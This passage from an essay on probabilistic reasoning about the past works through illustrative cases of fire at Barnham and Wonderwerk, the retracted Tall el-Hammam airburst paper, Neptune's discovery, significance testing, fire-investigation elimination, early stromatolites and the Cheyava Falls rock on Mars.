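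We multiply the probabilities, following the same rule that made the story about Margret and the chessmen less probable with each detail. The probability that people kept a fire there is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. The probability that they also lit it is half of that, about 34%. Someone could therefore reasonably believe that people kept a fire at the site but doubt that they lit it.

Even if further tests made it certain that something had heated the silt, the probability of fire-making would rise only from 34% to 36%. The four laboratory studies at Barnham are impressive, but they mostly provide evidence about whether and how the silt burned, and very little about who or what started the fire.

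Now suppose that finding pyrite is nine times as probable if people lit the fire as it is under any of the other possibilities (again, an invented figure):

| What happened | Before the pyrite | After the pyrite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing heated the silt | 5% | 1% |
| Something heated it elsewhere | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| It burned in place, but people didn't keep the fire | 17% | 5% |
| People kept a fire that they hadn't lit | 34% | 9% |
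| People lit the fire | 34% | 82% |

The pyrite raises the probability of fire-making to 82%. It also raises the probability that people kept a fire from 68% to about 92%, because the fire-making hypothesis is that they both lit a fire and kept it going.

The result depends heavily on the factor of nine. If finding pyrite were only twice as probable with fire-making as without it, perhaps because people often collected odd stones, the probability of fire-making would be 51%. So it matters how rare pyrite was around Barnham, how far the pieces lay from the hearth, and whether anyone had struck them.

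### Burnt bones at Wonderwerk Cave

Marin-Monfort and colleagues make a weaker claim about a much older site, Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa's Northern Cape province, which has layers with stone tools going back almost two million years. Earlier work had found burnt bone, wood ash and heat-damaged tools in Stratum 10, a layer about a million years old. The new study reports burning in the layer below it, Stratum 11.

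The bones come from mice and other small animals. Barn owls roosted in the cave for a very long time and coughed up pellets of fur and bone, which covered the floor. The bones burned when a fire reached that floor. They aren't leftovers from cooking, because people weren't eating these animals.

A fossil bone can look burnt when it isn't. Manganese turns bone black, and fluoride from groundwater can turn it white, much as a hot fire does. Peter Beaumont, who excavated Wonderwerk Cave between 1978 and 1996, thought that a white deposit in one of its older layers might be a hearth, but researchers who later examined it under a microscope found that it had nothing to do with ash or burning.

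The team therefore used two tests. The first, infrared spectroscopy, detects a change in the mineral structure of bone that occurs at about 537 °C and above. The second, a new method adapted from forensic science, was for white and grey bones. The researchers shone blue light on the bones and looked at them through a red filter. Burnt bones glowed red and unburnt ones disappeared. Black bones absorb the light, so the method doesn't work on them.

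In Stratum 11, both tests identified all 32 white and grey bones as burnt. In Stratum 10, the infrared test identified 26 of 39 as burnt, but only 21 of those glowed. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think the glow is the better guide where fluoride has altered the bones. They found no sign of such alteration in Stratum 11.

Only four of the ten dark bones from Stratum 11 tested as burnt, but the infrared test can't detect burning at lower temperatures. It failed to detect burning in the one dark bone that the researchers had burnt themselves. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a dark bone was never burnt.

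The 32 positive results show that white or grey colour is a reliable sign of heat in bones from this layer. They don't show that everything in the layer had burned, because the researchers sorted the bones by colour before testing them. The two tests are not completely independent, since both detect the effects of high temperatures on bone, and an unknown process that imitated those effects could cause false positives in both. But they depend on different physical properties, and they agreed about the modern bones that the team had burnt white or grey.

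The bones lay about 30 metres from what was then the entrance, and there is little sign that water or anything else moved them after they were deposited. This distance is the main argument against a wildfire. The argument is strong if the floor between was bare, but weaker if dry pellets covered it all the way from outside, since fire could have spread along them. However, two excavation squares five metres apart contained only burnt bones, while others had a mixture of burnt and unburnt ones, which is some evidence of several small fires rather than one that spread across the floor. A single freak fire is also unlikely because the burning occurs in two layers that formed tens of thousands of years apart.

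The team concludes that early humans, probably *Homo erectus*, brought fire into the cave more than once. In the Museo Nacional de Ciencias Naturales' *Scientists Discover the Oldest Evidence of Opportunistic and Recurrent Fire Use*, Michael Chazan, who leads research at the site, describes an opportunistic use of fire, in which people probably took it from outside and kept it going until it went out. According to Scientific American, they may have burned the owl pellets to make the fire last longer. However, the bones would look the same if the pellets had caught fire by accident.

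The age is less exact than some reports imply. The burnt bones lay in sediment that formed while the Earth's magnetic field was reversed, sometime between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago. They came from near the bottom of it, and the stone tools, the animal species and another dating method all point to the older end of the range. Archaeology's *Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago* (2026) quotes Chazan as "very comfortable" with 1.7 to 1.8 million years. It also describes the luminescence test as dating the bones, but the team used it only to test whether they had burned.

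The claim that people used fire is weaker than the claim that they made it, because it leaves open where the flame came from. People could carry a burning branch into a cave and add fuel without knowing how to start a fire. Wildfires were common on the African savanna, so people could have collected flames there, at least in some seasons. The Wonderwerk team doesn't claim that the people at the site made fire. The evidence for fire use at Wonderwerk can therefore be stronger than the evidence for fire-making at Barnham, even though Wonderwerk is more than twice as old.

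### The airburst at Tall el-Hammam

People have drawn much more dramatic conclusions from burnt material. In 2021 *Scientific Reports* published a paper by 21 authors about Tall el-Hammam, a Bronze Age city in the Jordan Valley. According to Retraction Watch's *Criticism engulfs paper claiming an asteroid destroyed Biblical Sodom and Gomorrah* (2021), the paper attributed the city's destruction in about 1650 BCE to a cosmic airburst, the explosion of an object from space in the atmosphere. The authors compared it to the 1908 airburst that flattened a forest near Tunguska, in Siberia. Their evidence included melted pottery and sediment, and quartz grains that they took to be shocked.

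The melted material makes it very likely that something was extremely hot, but the heat didn't necessarily come from the sky. Jaret and Harris (2022), in *No mineralogic or geochemical evidence of impact at Tall el-Hammam*, point out that Bronze Age people had kilns and smelted metal. Much of the melted glass was closely associated with pottery, and many specimens looked like the remelted ceramics that people throw on dumps. Some of the supposed signs of extreme temperature also occur in ancient slag, the waste from smelting. Geologists often use such signs to tell impact glass from volcanic glass, but the signs are much less useful in a city that had furnaces.

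Shocked quartz would have been better evidence, as it was for the end-Cretaceous impact, because no kiln produces enough pressure to make it. But Jaret and Harris argue that the quartz grains from Tall el-Hammam weren't shocked. Real shock features are flat, evenly spaced and of constant thickness, while the bands in these grains were uneven and varied in width. Most ran in directions also common in quartz that has undergone ordinary geological stress or heating.

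They have similar doubts about the metals. Some slags are rich in platinum or iridium, so a convincing case for a meteorite requires the whole group of related metals to be present in the proportions found in known meteorites. The paper reported only those two, measured with a technique that can overestimate platinum by up to four times.

Jaret and Harris require "uniquely diagnostic" evidence before anyone can claim an impact. This is stricter than the law of likelihood, under which several ambiguous traces can add up to a strong case. But here both standards lead to much the same conclusion. Ancient furnaces could account for both the melted pottery and the slag-like minerals. If they did, these traces would not be independent, so finding more of them would do little to favour an airburst.

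The physicist Mark Boslough and the historian Andy Bruno made a second criticism, about what an airburst does. Boslough, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing and correcting spread of misinformation about near-Earth objects, impacts, airbursts*, trace how retellings exaggerated the Tunguska explosion. The first investigator to reach the site guessed that the largest fallen trees were 44 to 88 centimetres thick, and later surveys supported the lower end of that range. A 1982 article in a creationist publication gave three feet (about 91 centimetres). The Tall el-Hammam paper gave a metre, and it cited the creationist article for the number of fallen trees, which was about four times too high.

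These errors matter because felling a thicker tree takes a stronger wind. If the Tunguska blast was weaker than the paper claimed, a blast of that size would be less likely to destroy a city or melt its pottery. The mistake was in an auxiliary assumption, but it made the traces seem more probable under the airburst hypothesis than they were.

*Scientific Reports* retracted the paper by Bunch, LeCompte and colleagues on 24 April 2025. In the *Retraction Note* (2025), the editors cite both the errors in method, analysis and interpretation that Jaret and Harris had described and the inadequate support for the comparison with Tunguska. They write that the data did not sufficiently support the claim that an airburst destroyed the city, and that they no longer had confidence in the paper's conclusions. Eleven authors disagreed with the retraction, nine did not reply, and one had died.

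The paper also had image problems that the retraction note doesn't mention. In 2022 the authors acknowledged "inappropriate" manipulation of several dozen images and published the originals, according to Retraction Watch's *Sodom comet paper to be retracted two years after editor's note* (2025).

Six of the authors replied that they agreed with Boslough and Bruno's points but that none of these affected the conclusion, and they again cited the melted pottery and sediment. Nobody disputes that the material melted, but citing it does not answer the criticism, because the comparison with Tunguska was part of the reason for thinking that an airburst could have melted it.

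In later papers, which UC Santa Barbara describes, the proponents argue that airbursts can leave a wider range of fractures in quartz than geologists usually accept, and they examine sediment from Tunguska to support this. Tunguska is a sensible place to look because an airburst certainly happened there. But to use the fractures as evidence of an airburst at Tall el-Hammam, they would also need to show that quartz from ordinary ruins, kilns and slag heaps seldom has them.

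## Rejecting one explanation without accepting another

Critics of the hypothesis that an airburst destroyed Tall el-Hammam could object to it without saying what did destroy the city. In the simplest cases, it is clearly possible to reject one explanation before finding another, although many people consider such an objection incomplete.

Suppose someone claims that a stone tomb stayed sealed from 1200 until archaeologists opened it last week. If so, it can't contain anything made after 1200. The archaeologists find a coin minted in 1450 on the floor. The claim is false, and they can be sure of that without knowing who opened the tomb, or when. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens:

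- If H is true, then E is true.
- E is false.
- Therefore H is false.

Strict refutation of this kind needs no prior probability and no rival hypothesis. But few historical hypotheses entail much without auxiliary assumptions. For example, "People abandoned this village by 1200" rules out later coins only if no traveller dropped one there afterwards. A later coin therefore shows that at least one of the hypothesis and the assumption about travellers is false, but not which.

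### The orbit of Uranus

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists are always in this position, because they need a whole group of theories to derive any prediction. When the prediction fails, he wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example, an experiment by Léon Foucault. Physicists expected light to travel faster in water than in air if it consisted of particles, as Newton thought, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem replied that the error might lie in an assumption about how water acts on the particles. He thought that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to.

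The best-known case concerns Uranus, which by the 1840s was clearly not following the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Their calculation also assumed they knew of every body pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each dropped that assumption and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. Le Verrier presented his predicted position on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. According to the American Physical Society, Galle and a colleague found Neptune on 23 September, within one degree of the predicted position, after searching for less than an hour.

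Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, argues that it was reasonable to blame the assumption that nothing else was pulling on Uranus, even before anyone had seen a planet beyond Uranus. Astronomers knew so little about that region that the assumption was only a convenient one. He thinks the failed prediction would have counted seriously against Newton's law only if they had had good reason to believe that there was no such planet.

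Invented numbers can illustrate his point. Suppose astronomers gave Newton's law a probability of 90% and the assumption 60%, and treated the two as independent. Suppose also that the observed orbit is impossible if both are true, and equally probable whether the law, the assumption or both are false. The probability of the law then falls only to 78%, while that of the assumption falls to 13%. But if a thorough search had already raised the assumption's probability to 99%, the law's would have fallen to 8%. How much a failed prediction counts against a theory therefore depends on how well people have checked the other assumptions behind the prediction.

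A planet invented to save a theory can look like the kind of adjustment after the fact that people should distrust. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses a calculation by the physicist Edwin Jaynes to show why this one was different. The likelihood ratio for "there is another planet" over "the deviations are only errors of measurement" is

exp(½ × z² × λ/(1 + λ)) / √(1 + λ)

Here z measures how closely the deviations follow the pattern that the planet would cause, and λ is large if the hypothesis allowed the planet's pull a wide range of strengths compared with the errors in the data. The square root penalizes the hypothesis for allowing that range. With λ at 99 (an invented value), a z of 5 favours the planet by about 24,000 to 1, but a z of 1 favours measurement error by 6 to 1. So adding a planet helps only if the deviations follow the pattern it would cause closely enough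 to outweigh the penalty.

This calculation assumes Newton's law on both sides, so it can't show that the law was better than some other law of gravity. To test that, Costa uses Mercury, whose orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law implied (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. If Vulcan could have had any of a wide range of masses and orbits, a shift of 43 arcseconds was not very surprising. But astronomers searched for decades without finding it. Once Costa includes those searches, the evidence favors Einstein's general relativity, which predicts 43 arcseconds with nothing to adjust, over Vulcan by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. That figure depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve, where such models are least trustworthy, but the result still clearly favors general relativity.

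Costa concludes that scientists never refute a theory in isolation and only eliminate it in favour of a better one. The sealed tomb is a counterexample, but Costa may be right about hypotheses that only make what happened improbable.

### Improbable events and false hypotheses

Most hypotheses about the past are of this kind. Sober shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that we cannot adapt modus tollens to them by arguing that if H makes E very improbable, and E happened, then H is probably false.

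In a fair lottery with a million tickets, the winning ticket always had a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If that were a reason to think the lottery was rigged, we would have the same reason to suspect every lottery of that size.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the organisers did rig the draw, and that if they did, they were equally likely to have picked any ticket. The chance that they rigged it for the winning ticket was then only one in 100 million, and after the draw the probability of rigging is still 1%. But if the winner is one organiser's sister, and half of the original 1% was the chance that he would rig the draw for her, the probability of rigging rises to over 99.9%. Both results are equally improbable in a fair draw, but the second is suspicious because a believable alternative, that the organiser rigged the draw for his sister, makes it much more probable.

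If we keep records for long enough, any theory of a chancy process will give our observations a probability below any fixed limit, even one far lower than one in a million. The biologist Richard Dawkins once proposed a limit of one in 100 billion billion for theories of how life began on Earth, roughly his figure for the number of planets in the universe. Sober answers with a roulette wheel on which double zero has a probability of 1/38. Suppose that double zero comes up about 100 times in 3,800 spins, as expected. The probability of that exact sequence of results is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰, far below Dawkins's limit.

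Under the law of likelihood, an event can favour a hypothesis that makes it improbable, if the rival hypothesis makes it even less probable. In an example that Sober takes from Royall, drawing a white ball favours the hypothesis that the urn has 2% white balls over the hypothesis that it has 0.0001%, by 20,000 to 1. The law therefore conflicts even with the more cautious suggestion that an improbable event is at least some evidence against the hypothesis.

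### Chance and design

Sober criticizes an argument for intelligent design by the biochemist Michael Behe. Behe argues that some biological systems, such as the one that makes blood clot, do nothing useful until many parts are in place. He concludes that gradual natural selection could not have produced them, or was very unlikely to, and that nobody has any idea what other natural process might have. He then declares that an intelligent agent designed them.

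Sober points out that Behe shifts, on a single page, between claiming that evolution could not produce irreducibly complex systems and claiming that it was very unlikely to. The two claims lead to different arguments. If evolutionary theory entailed that no such system could exist, blood clotting would refute it. The strictest version of the theory, in which every small step has to bring an advantage, may entail this. But evolutionary theory also allows traits to spread by chance, so at most it makes these systems improbable. Whether that is evidence for design depends on how likely a designer would be to make them, which Behe doesn't say.

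A proponent of design could reply that a designer who wanted exactly this system, and was able to make it, would certainly have made it. This builds the observation into the hypothesis. Opponents can do the same by saying that natural selection produced exactly this system, and then neither side would have learned anything.

In the *Conclusion* of *Evidence and Evolution*, Sober (2012) says that people test a hypothesis "the lazy way" when they attack one competitor and declare their own view the only one left. He grants that this would be valid if there were only two possibilities and the facts strictly contradicted one of them, but neither condition holds here.

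People were making this mistake long before Behe. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been christened in London in each of the previous 82 years. If a year with more boys was as likely as a year with more girls, the probability of this was 1 in 2⁸², or about 1 in 5 × 10²⁴. Arbuthnot rejected chance and concluded that divine providence was responsible. The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli replied that throwing a die with 35 faces, 18 for boys and 17 for girls, would give much the same figures. Arbuthnot was right that boys and girls are not equally likely, but his calculation gave no reason to prefer providence to a slightly uneven chance.

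### Significance tests

*On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) describes Arbuthnot's calculation as the earliest recorded significance test. R. A. Fisher developed the modern version in the 1920s. A researcher starts with a null hypothesis, for example that a fertiliser makes no difference to the harvest. She then calculates the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is small, often below 0.05, she rejects the null hypothesis. As *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) points out, Fisher designed the test to probe only that hypothesis, not to evaluate alternatives.

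Fisher said that after such a result, either something very rare has happened or the hypothesis is false. Sober agrees, but denies that this is evidence against the hypothesis, because the same is true whenever someone wins a lottery.

Fisher's most famous example suggests that he did have rival hypotheses in mind. A colleague claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In the test, she had to pick out the four milk-first cups from eight. There are 70 ways to choose four cups, so someone who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of getting every cup right and the same chance of getting every cup wrong. *R. A. Fisher's Exact Test Revisited* (2024) observes that Fisher would have rejected guessing only if she got every cup right, although both results are equally improbable under the null hypothesis. The natural explanation is that he was considering the possibility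 that she could taste the difference.

Around 1930, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an explicit alternative hypothesis, which let them calculate how often a test would miss a real effect. According to *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), Fisher accused them of mental confusion. Others have objected that rejecting a hypothesis is pointless when no alternative explanation is available. *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?* (2016) replies that Fisher had an implicit alternative, the negation of the null hypothesis. But this catch-all hypothesis doesn't give the data a definite probability.

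Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi give the best defence of testing a theory without a rival in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They argue that scientists can tell a theory is in serious trouble before anyone has a better one. By 1900, Newtonian physics could not explain the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies. It was clear that physics would have to change, though relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Physicists today also agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be exactly right, but they haven't agreed on a replacement.

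The modern example is a case of strict logic, because two theories that contradict each other can't both be true. The example from 1900 is harder for Sober. He could say that physicists had rough alternatives to Newton's theory even then. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance very slightly faster than Newton's law says. Hall's law was wrong, but it showed that a small change to the theory could make the observations much more probable.

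Rival hypotheses also affect what a tester chooses to measure. If a coin is fair, every exact sequence of 1,000 tosses is equally improbable, so she has to pick some feature of the sequence, such as the number of heads. She picks that feature because biased coins are a real possibility. If she gets 600 heads, the p-value is less than one in a billion, and the result favours a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over a fair one by more than 500 million to 1. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, Deborah Mayo and David Cox, who defend significance tests, write that alternatives "lurk in the undergrowth" when the tester chooses what to measure. That seems accurate, and the tests usually work because testers choose measures with alternatives in mind.

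The kind of hypothesis being tested also matters. Gelman and Shalizi mostly test statistical models they already know to be approximations, to find out where the models fail. They lose little by rejecting one, because they were sure from the start that a better model existed. But "people lit a campfire here" may be exactly true, so anyone who rejects it because of one improbable trace risks rejecting a true hypothesis.

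### Rejecting A without believing B

An example with invented numbers shows how much it takes to reject a hypothesis. Archaeologists excavate a village that burned down. They assign a prior of 0.5 to hypothesis A, that the fire was an accident, 0.3 to hypothesis B, that attackers set it, and 0.2 to a catch-all hypothesis, that it had some other cause. They then find arrowheads stuck in the charred doorposts. The probability of this evidence is 0.001 after an accident and 0.2 after an attack. Nobody can say what it is under the catch-all, so the table includes several values.

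| Probability of the trace under the catch-all | A: accident | B: attack | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 85.1% | 14.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 59.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 37.4% | 62.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 23.0% | 76.8% |

The probability of an accident is below 1% in every row, so the archaeologists can reject that explanation without determining the unknown value. The probability of an attack ranges from 23% to 99%, and in the bottom row it is lower than it was before anyone found the arrowheads.

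The accident is finished because the attack hypothesis puts a ceiling on its probability:

P(A|E) ≤ P(A) × P(E|A) / [P(A) × P(E|A) + P(B) × P(E|B)]

Here the probability of A is at most 0.0005/0.0605, or about 0.8%. Considering further hypotheses can only increase the denominator and lower that probability. To reject A, the archaeologists need a rival that does much better than A, but they don't have to believe the rival.

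If they had no figure for the attack either, the ceiling would disappear. They would know only that the trace has a probability of 0.001 after an accident and an unknown probability otherwise. If that unknown probability is 1, the probability of an accident falls to 0.1%. If it is 0.00001, the probability of an accident rises to 99%, because the arrowheads would be even less probable if the fire was not an accident. *Statistics, Foundations of* states the general condition that the observation must be improbable under the hypothesis compared with its overall probability.

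The rival explanation also has to be credible. With the same likelihoods, an attack needs a prior probability of about 25% to keep the posterior probability of an accident below 1%. A prior of 0.25% would only keep it to 50% or less. Likelihoodists who refuse to use priors can therefore say that the trace favours an attack over an accident by 200 to 1, but not that anyone should reject the accident explanation.

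Rejecting a hypothesis without accepting another is justified in two situations. The first is strict refutation, where the hypothesis and some well-checked assumptions together entail something false. The second is when at least one credible rival makes the evidence much more probable than the hypothesis does, even if other possibilities remain open. Both situations require checking the assumptions. For example, if hunters had shot the arrowheads into the doorposts years earlier, the arrowheads would not be evidence about the fire.

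Refusing to accept a hypothesis takes much less than disproving it. The airburst was an unlikely way for a Bronze Age city to end, and once critics had undermined the evidence for it, it was unlikely again, even though they had not proved that it didn't happen.

### "Then what did cause it?"

Archaeologists can answer this question and still reject the accident. They can say that the cause was either an attack or something they haven't listed, and that they don't know how likely each is. They would be wrong to choose the attack merely to have an answer.

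Some fire investigators used to identify the cause of a fire by eliminating every other cause they could think of, even if they had no evidence for the one that remained. They called this method "negative corpus". NFPA 921, the standard American guide to fire investigation, first rejected it in 2011, according to *The Death of Negative Corpus* (Smith, 2012).

In *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima*, Ostrer (2024) applied the guide to a fire that killed two people in Trenton on Christmas Day 2021. A detective had ruled out cigarettes, machinery, chemicals and wiring, and concluded that somebody had deliberately held a flame to something on the porch. Judge Ostrer found that the detective had not really eliminated wiring, because electrical wires ran beside the door where the fire started and nobody had examined them in a laboratory. The judge also found no evidence of anything on the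 porch for a flame to ignite. An expert testified that a match can't set fire to a wooden doorsill by itself, any more than it can light a log. The judge allowed the detective to testify about where the fire began, but not about its cause.

The guide requires investigators to call the cause "undetermined" if they have rejected every hypothesis or if two or more remain. That may be too strict when one remaining hypothesis is far more probable than the other. The guide still calls elimination an integral part of the scientific method. Elimination gives the right answer if the list of causes is complete and the tests are reliable. If the list includes a catch-all, rejecting another hypothesis makes the catch-all more probable too. In the burnt village, a trace that ruled out an accident and was equally probable under the other hypotheses would raise the probability of an attack from 30% to 60%,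 and that of "something else" from 20% to 40%.

In his 1890 essay *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the American geologist Chamberlin recommends that investigators try to think of every reasonable explanation before they get attached to one. He compared a scientist's feelings about a new theory to a parent's love for a child. The scientist looks for facts that suit the theory and neglects the rest, until a hasty guess has become a "ruling theory". Someone with several hypotheses is less likely to have a favourite. Each hypothesis also suggests observations that the others would not. Elliott and Brook's *Revisiting Chamberlin* (2007) connects his method with the modern debate over whether to test a single null hypothesis or compare several models.

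Chamberlin also saw a problem that affects even a complete list of explanations. Geologists in his day disagreed about what had formed the basins of the Great Lakes. Some said the basins were old river valleys that had become blocked, others that glaciers had dug them out, and others that the Earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought that all three had happened and that none was enough by itself. If we treat these causes as rivals, evidence of river valleys will wrongly seem to rule out glaciers. To reason by elimination, we would have to compare all seven combinations of the three causes, such as "glaciers alone" and "glaciers and valleys". Evidence that glaciers could not have dug the basins unaided rules out only one of the seven. Geologists who settled on a combination would still have to estimate how much each cause contributed, and Chamberlin complained that students would rather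 hear that glaciers scooped out the lakes.

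## Explanations nobody has thought of: the search for early life

Geologists who follow Chamberlin's advice can consider every explanation that anyone has proposed, but not one that nobody has thought of. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen used this limit as an objection to inference to the best explanation. He argued that the explanation we choose may be the best of a bad lot, because every explanation on our list may be false. We can find the best one by comparing them, but anyone who believes it needs a separate reason to think that the true explanation is on the list.

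Van Fraassen's objection shows only that a list might be incomplete, but Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists' lists often are. Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and help to form the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material, though his evidence would have supported that idea about as well. Stanford calls a missed possibility like this an unconceived alternative. He concludes that since earlier scientists so often missed serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

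Peter Lipton replied to van Fraassen that scientists use background theories to rank explanations. If they rank them reliably, those theories must be mostly true. Scientists also chose those theories from lists of candidates, so they must have some ability to get the truth onto a list. This is a reasonable answer to a general sceptic, but a geologist can know plenty of true chemistry and still miss the process that made a particular rock. A more cautious reply claims only that one explanation is better than the others on the list, and allows for a catch-all hypothesis that the true explanation is not among them.

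The most useful reply is that people have searched some sets of possibilities much more thoroughly than others. In *Confidence of Life Detection*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues quote Stanford's concession that we are often "rightly confident" that we have exhausted the plausible explanations. For example, nobody expects a new explanation of the broken window that doesn't involve a ball, a bird or something else that breaks glass.

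An example with invented numbers shows why the search matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an undiscovered process can produce a certain trace without life and, if it exists, researchers have a 10% chance of finding it in each year they look. If they find nothing for two years, the probability that it exists is still 45%. After twenty years of finding nothing, it is 11%. This assumes they keep looking in new places, since repeating the same search would teach them much less.

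### Strelley Pool and Isua

Claims about the earliest life are a good test of these arguments because many of the claims depend on ruling out other causes. In 1980 the geologist Donald Lowe concluded that the layered structures at Strelley Pool were stromatolites, built by microbes. In 1994 he changed his mind and suggested that hot, mineral-rich (hydrothermal) water might have formed them without life. Reinhard points out that this explanation fitted what geologists then knew about the ancient environment.

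Further discoveries made the biological explanation more likely again. In 2000 Hans Hofmann described structures from the region that were more varied than those Lowe had studied. In 2003 another team found the rare-earth elements that indicate a shallow sea. A team led by Abigail Allwood then sampled the rocks along a 10-kilometre line and identified seven types of stromatolite. The stromatolites were most varied and abundant on what had been reef platforms along a shoreline. They were scarce, poorly developed or absent in rocks that had formed in deeper water or near volcanic or hydrothermal activity. If hot water had made the structures, they should be more common near hydrothermal activity.

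Geologists had doubted that stromatolites could survive at Isua, in Greenland, because heat and pressure had transformed most of the rock there several times. In 2016, after old snow had melted, Allen Nutman and his colleagues reported layered structures 1 to 4 centimetres tall in rock about 3.7 billion years old. They considered four features that known non-biological processes failed to explain, and wrote that they could "rule out" an origin without life.

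Two years later, Allwood and her colleagues explained the structures as ordinary layers of rock that had been squeezed and chemically altered. A team led by Michael Zawaski also criticised the biological interpretation in 2020. Some of the structures don't point upwards, as stromatolites should if they grew towards the light, and they lack the consistent layering of accepted examples. Nutman's team attributed such problems to later deformation. They also cited carbonate minerals in the rock as a sign of an ancient sea, but critics replied that bands of carbonate run through the whole area, and most contain nothing like a stromatolite. Nutman has answered the critics, and the dispute continues.

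Reinhard thinks the difference between direct and circumstantial traces helps explain why the Australian claim has fared better. The layers are a direct trace if microbes made them, while the chemistry of the surrounding rock is a circumstantial one. At Strelley Pool both kinds support the same conclusion. At Isua even the critics accept that the rocks formed in the sea, but they see no evidence of shallow water.

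For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that the layers are five times as probable with microbes as without them, and that the prior probability of microbes is 40% in a shallow sea and 5% where nothing indicates a shallow sea. The layers then raise the probability of microbes to 77% in the first case and only 21% in the second.

The structures at Isua are also worse direct traces, so the environment is only part of the explanation. But the pattern at Strelley Pool also helps against explanations nobody has thought of, because an unknown process would have to account for why the structures are common on the reefs and rare elsewhere, as well as how rock can form in layers. That rules out some possibilities in advance, but not all of them, and researchers have produced similar structures in experiments without life. In 2006, the palaeobiologist J. William Schopf doubted that anyone could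 prove beyond question that most reported stromatolites were biological.

### Presuming that there was no life

Reinhard reports that some researchers would assume, as a "null hypothesis", that a possible trace of early life has a non-biological origin until the evidence excludes it. In *Life on the Edge*, Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) defend a similar rule for planets around other stars, treating life as the "hypothesis of last resort". They cite a long history of mistaken claims, from canals on Mars onwards. They also argue that a confirmed case of life elsewhere would be so informative that astronomers should look for signals with few false positives, even if they miss many inhabited planets.

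If life is rare, most planets with the signal may be lifeless even when the false positive rate is low, just as most people who test positive for a rare disease may not have it. As Arthur and colleagues stress, the number of false positives depends on how common lifeless planets are as well as on how often they produce the signal.

This suggests a good reason for the presumption, which is that life may be rare. But then the presumption is a conclusion about the prior probability of life, and people should have to defend it with evidence. It should also vary from place to place. Life certainly existed on Earth at some point, so a very low prior for microbes in a shallow sea 3.4 billion years ago is harder to defend than one for microbes on Mars.

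The presumption can also be a rule against publicly announcing the discovery of life until the evidence is strong, because false alarms do harm. That rule is sensible, but it gives no reason to believe that the trace is non-biological. If geologists can't exclude a non-biological origin for the structures at Isua, they have only failed to establish a biological one. To conclude that deformation made the structures, they need positive evidence of deformation, and Allwood's team did offer some.

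It is hard to decide what should overturn the presumption. Researchers can never exclude every possible non-biological cause, including those nobody has thought of. But requiring them to exclude only the known causes sets a standard that is easy to meet when they have hardly begun to look for others.

### The leopard spots on Mars

In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover examined a rock named Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley at the edge of Jezero Crater. It is a reddish mudstone covered in pale, dark-rimmed spots about 0.2 to 1 millimetre across, which the mission's scientists called leopard spots. It also contains smaller dark specks, which they called poppy seeds.

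Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues (2025) report in *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* that the specks and the rims of the spots contain an iron phosphate, probably vivianite, and that the pale centres contain an iron sulfide, probably greigite. The spots and specks have irregular shapes and aren't sorted into layers as grains dropped by water would be, so they probably formed in the mud after it had settled. The rover also detected organic matter, meaning carbon compounds that may or may not come from living things.

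Both minerals contain reduced iron, which is iron that has gained electrons, and the sulfide also contains reduced sulfur. The organic matter probably supplied the electrons. The mudstone with the strongest organic signal was the least red and seemed to contain the most vivianite and greigite. A mudstone across the valley, in which the rover detected no organic matter, was the reddest and contained the least of both minerals.

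Hurowitz and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that all of this happened at low temperatures without life. They consider several ways it could have done so:

| Non-biological route | What stands in its way |
|---|---|
| Organic matter from meteorites or Martian chemistry reduced the iron | Many organic compounds can do this at 10 to 80 °C, but nobody knows whether those in this rock can |
| Iron in the water reacted with pyrite and was reduced | This needs pyrite grains and acidic water, and the rock seems to have had neither |
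| Volcanic gases supplied the sulfide | The gases would have had to travel from a hot source, and the rover had seen no sign of one |
| Organic matter reduced sulfate to sulfide | This is extremely slow below 150 to 200 °C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot |

The iron is therefore fairly easy to explain without life, but the sulfide is much harder. Microbes could explain both. On Earth, some microbes get energy by using organic matter to reduce iron, and others by using it to reduce sulfate. Vivianite and greigite can form as by-products. Reducing iron usually yields more energy, so microbes might have used up the available iron first and then reduced sulfate where organic matter remained. That would explain why the sulfide is in the centres of the spots.

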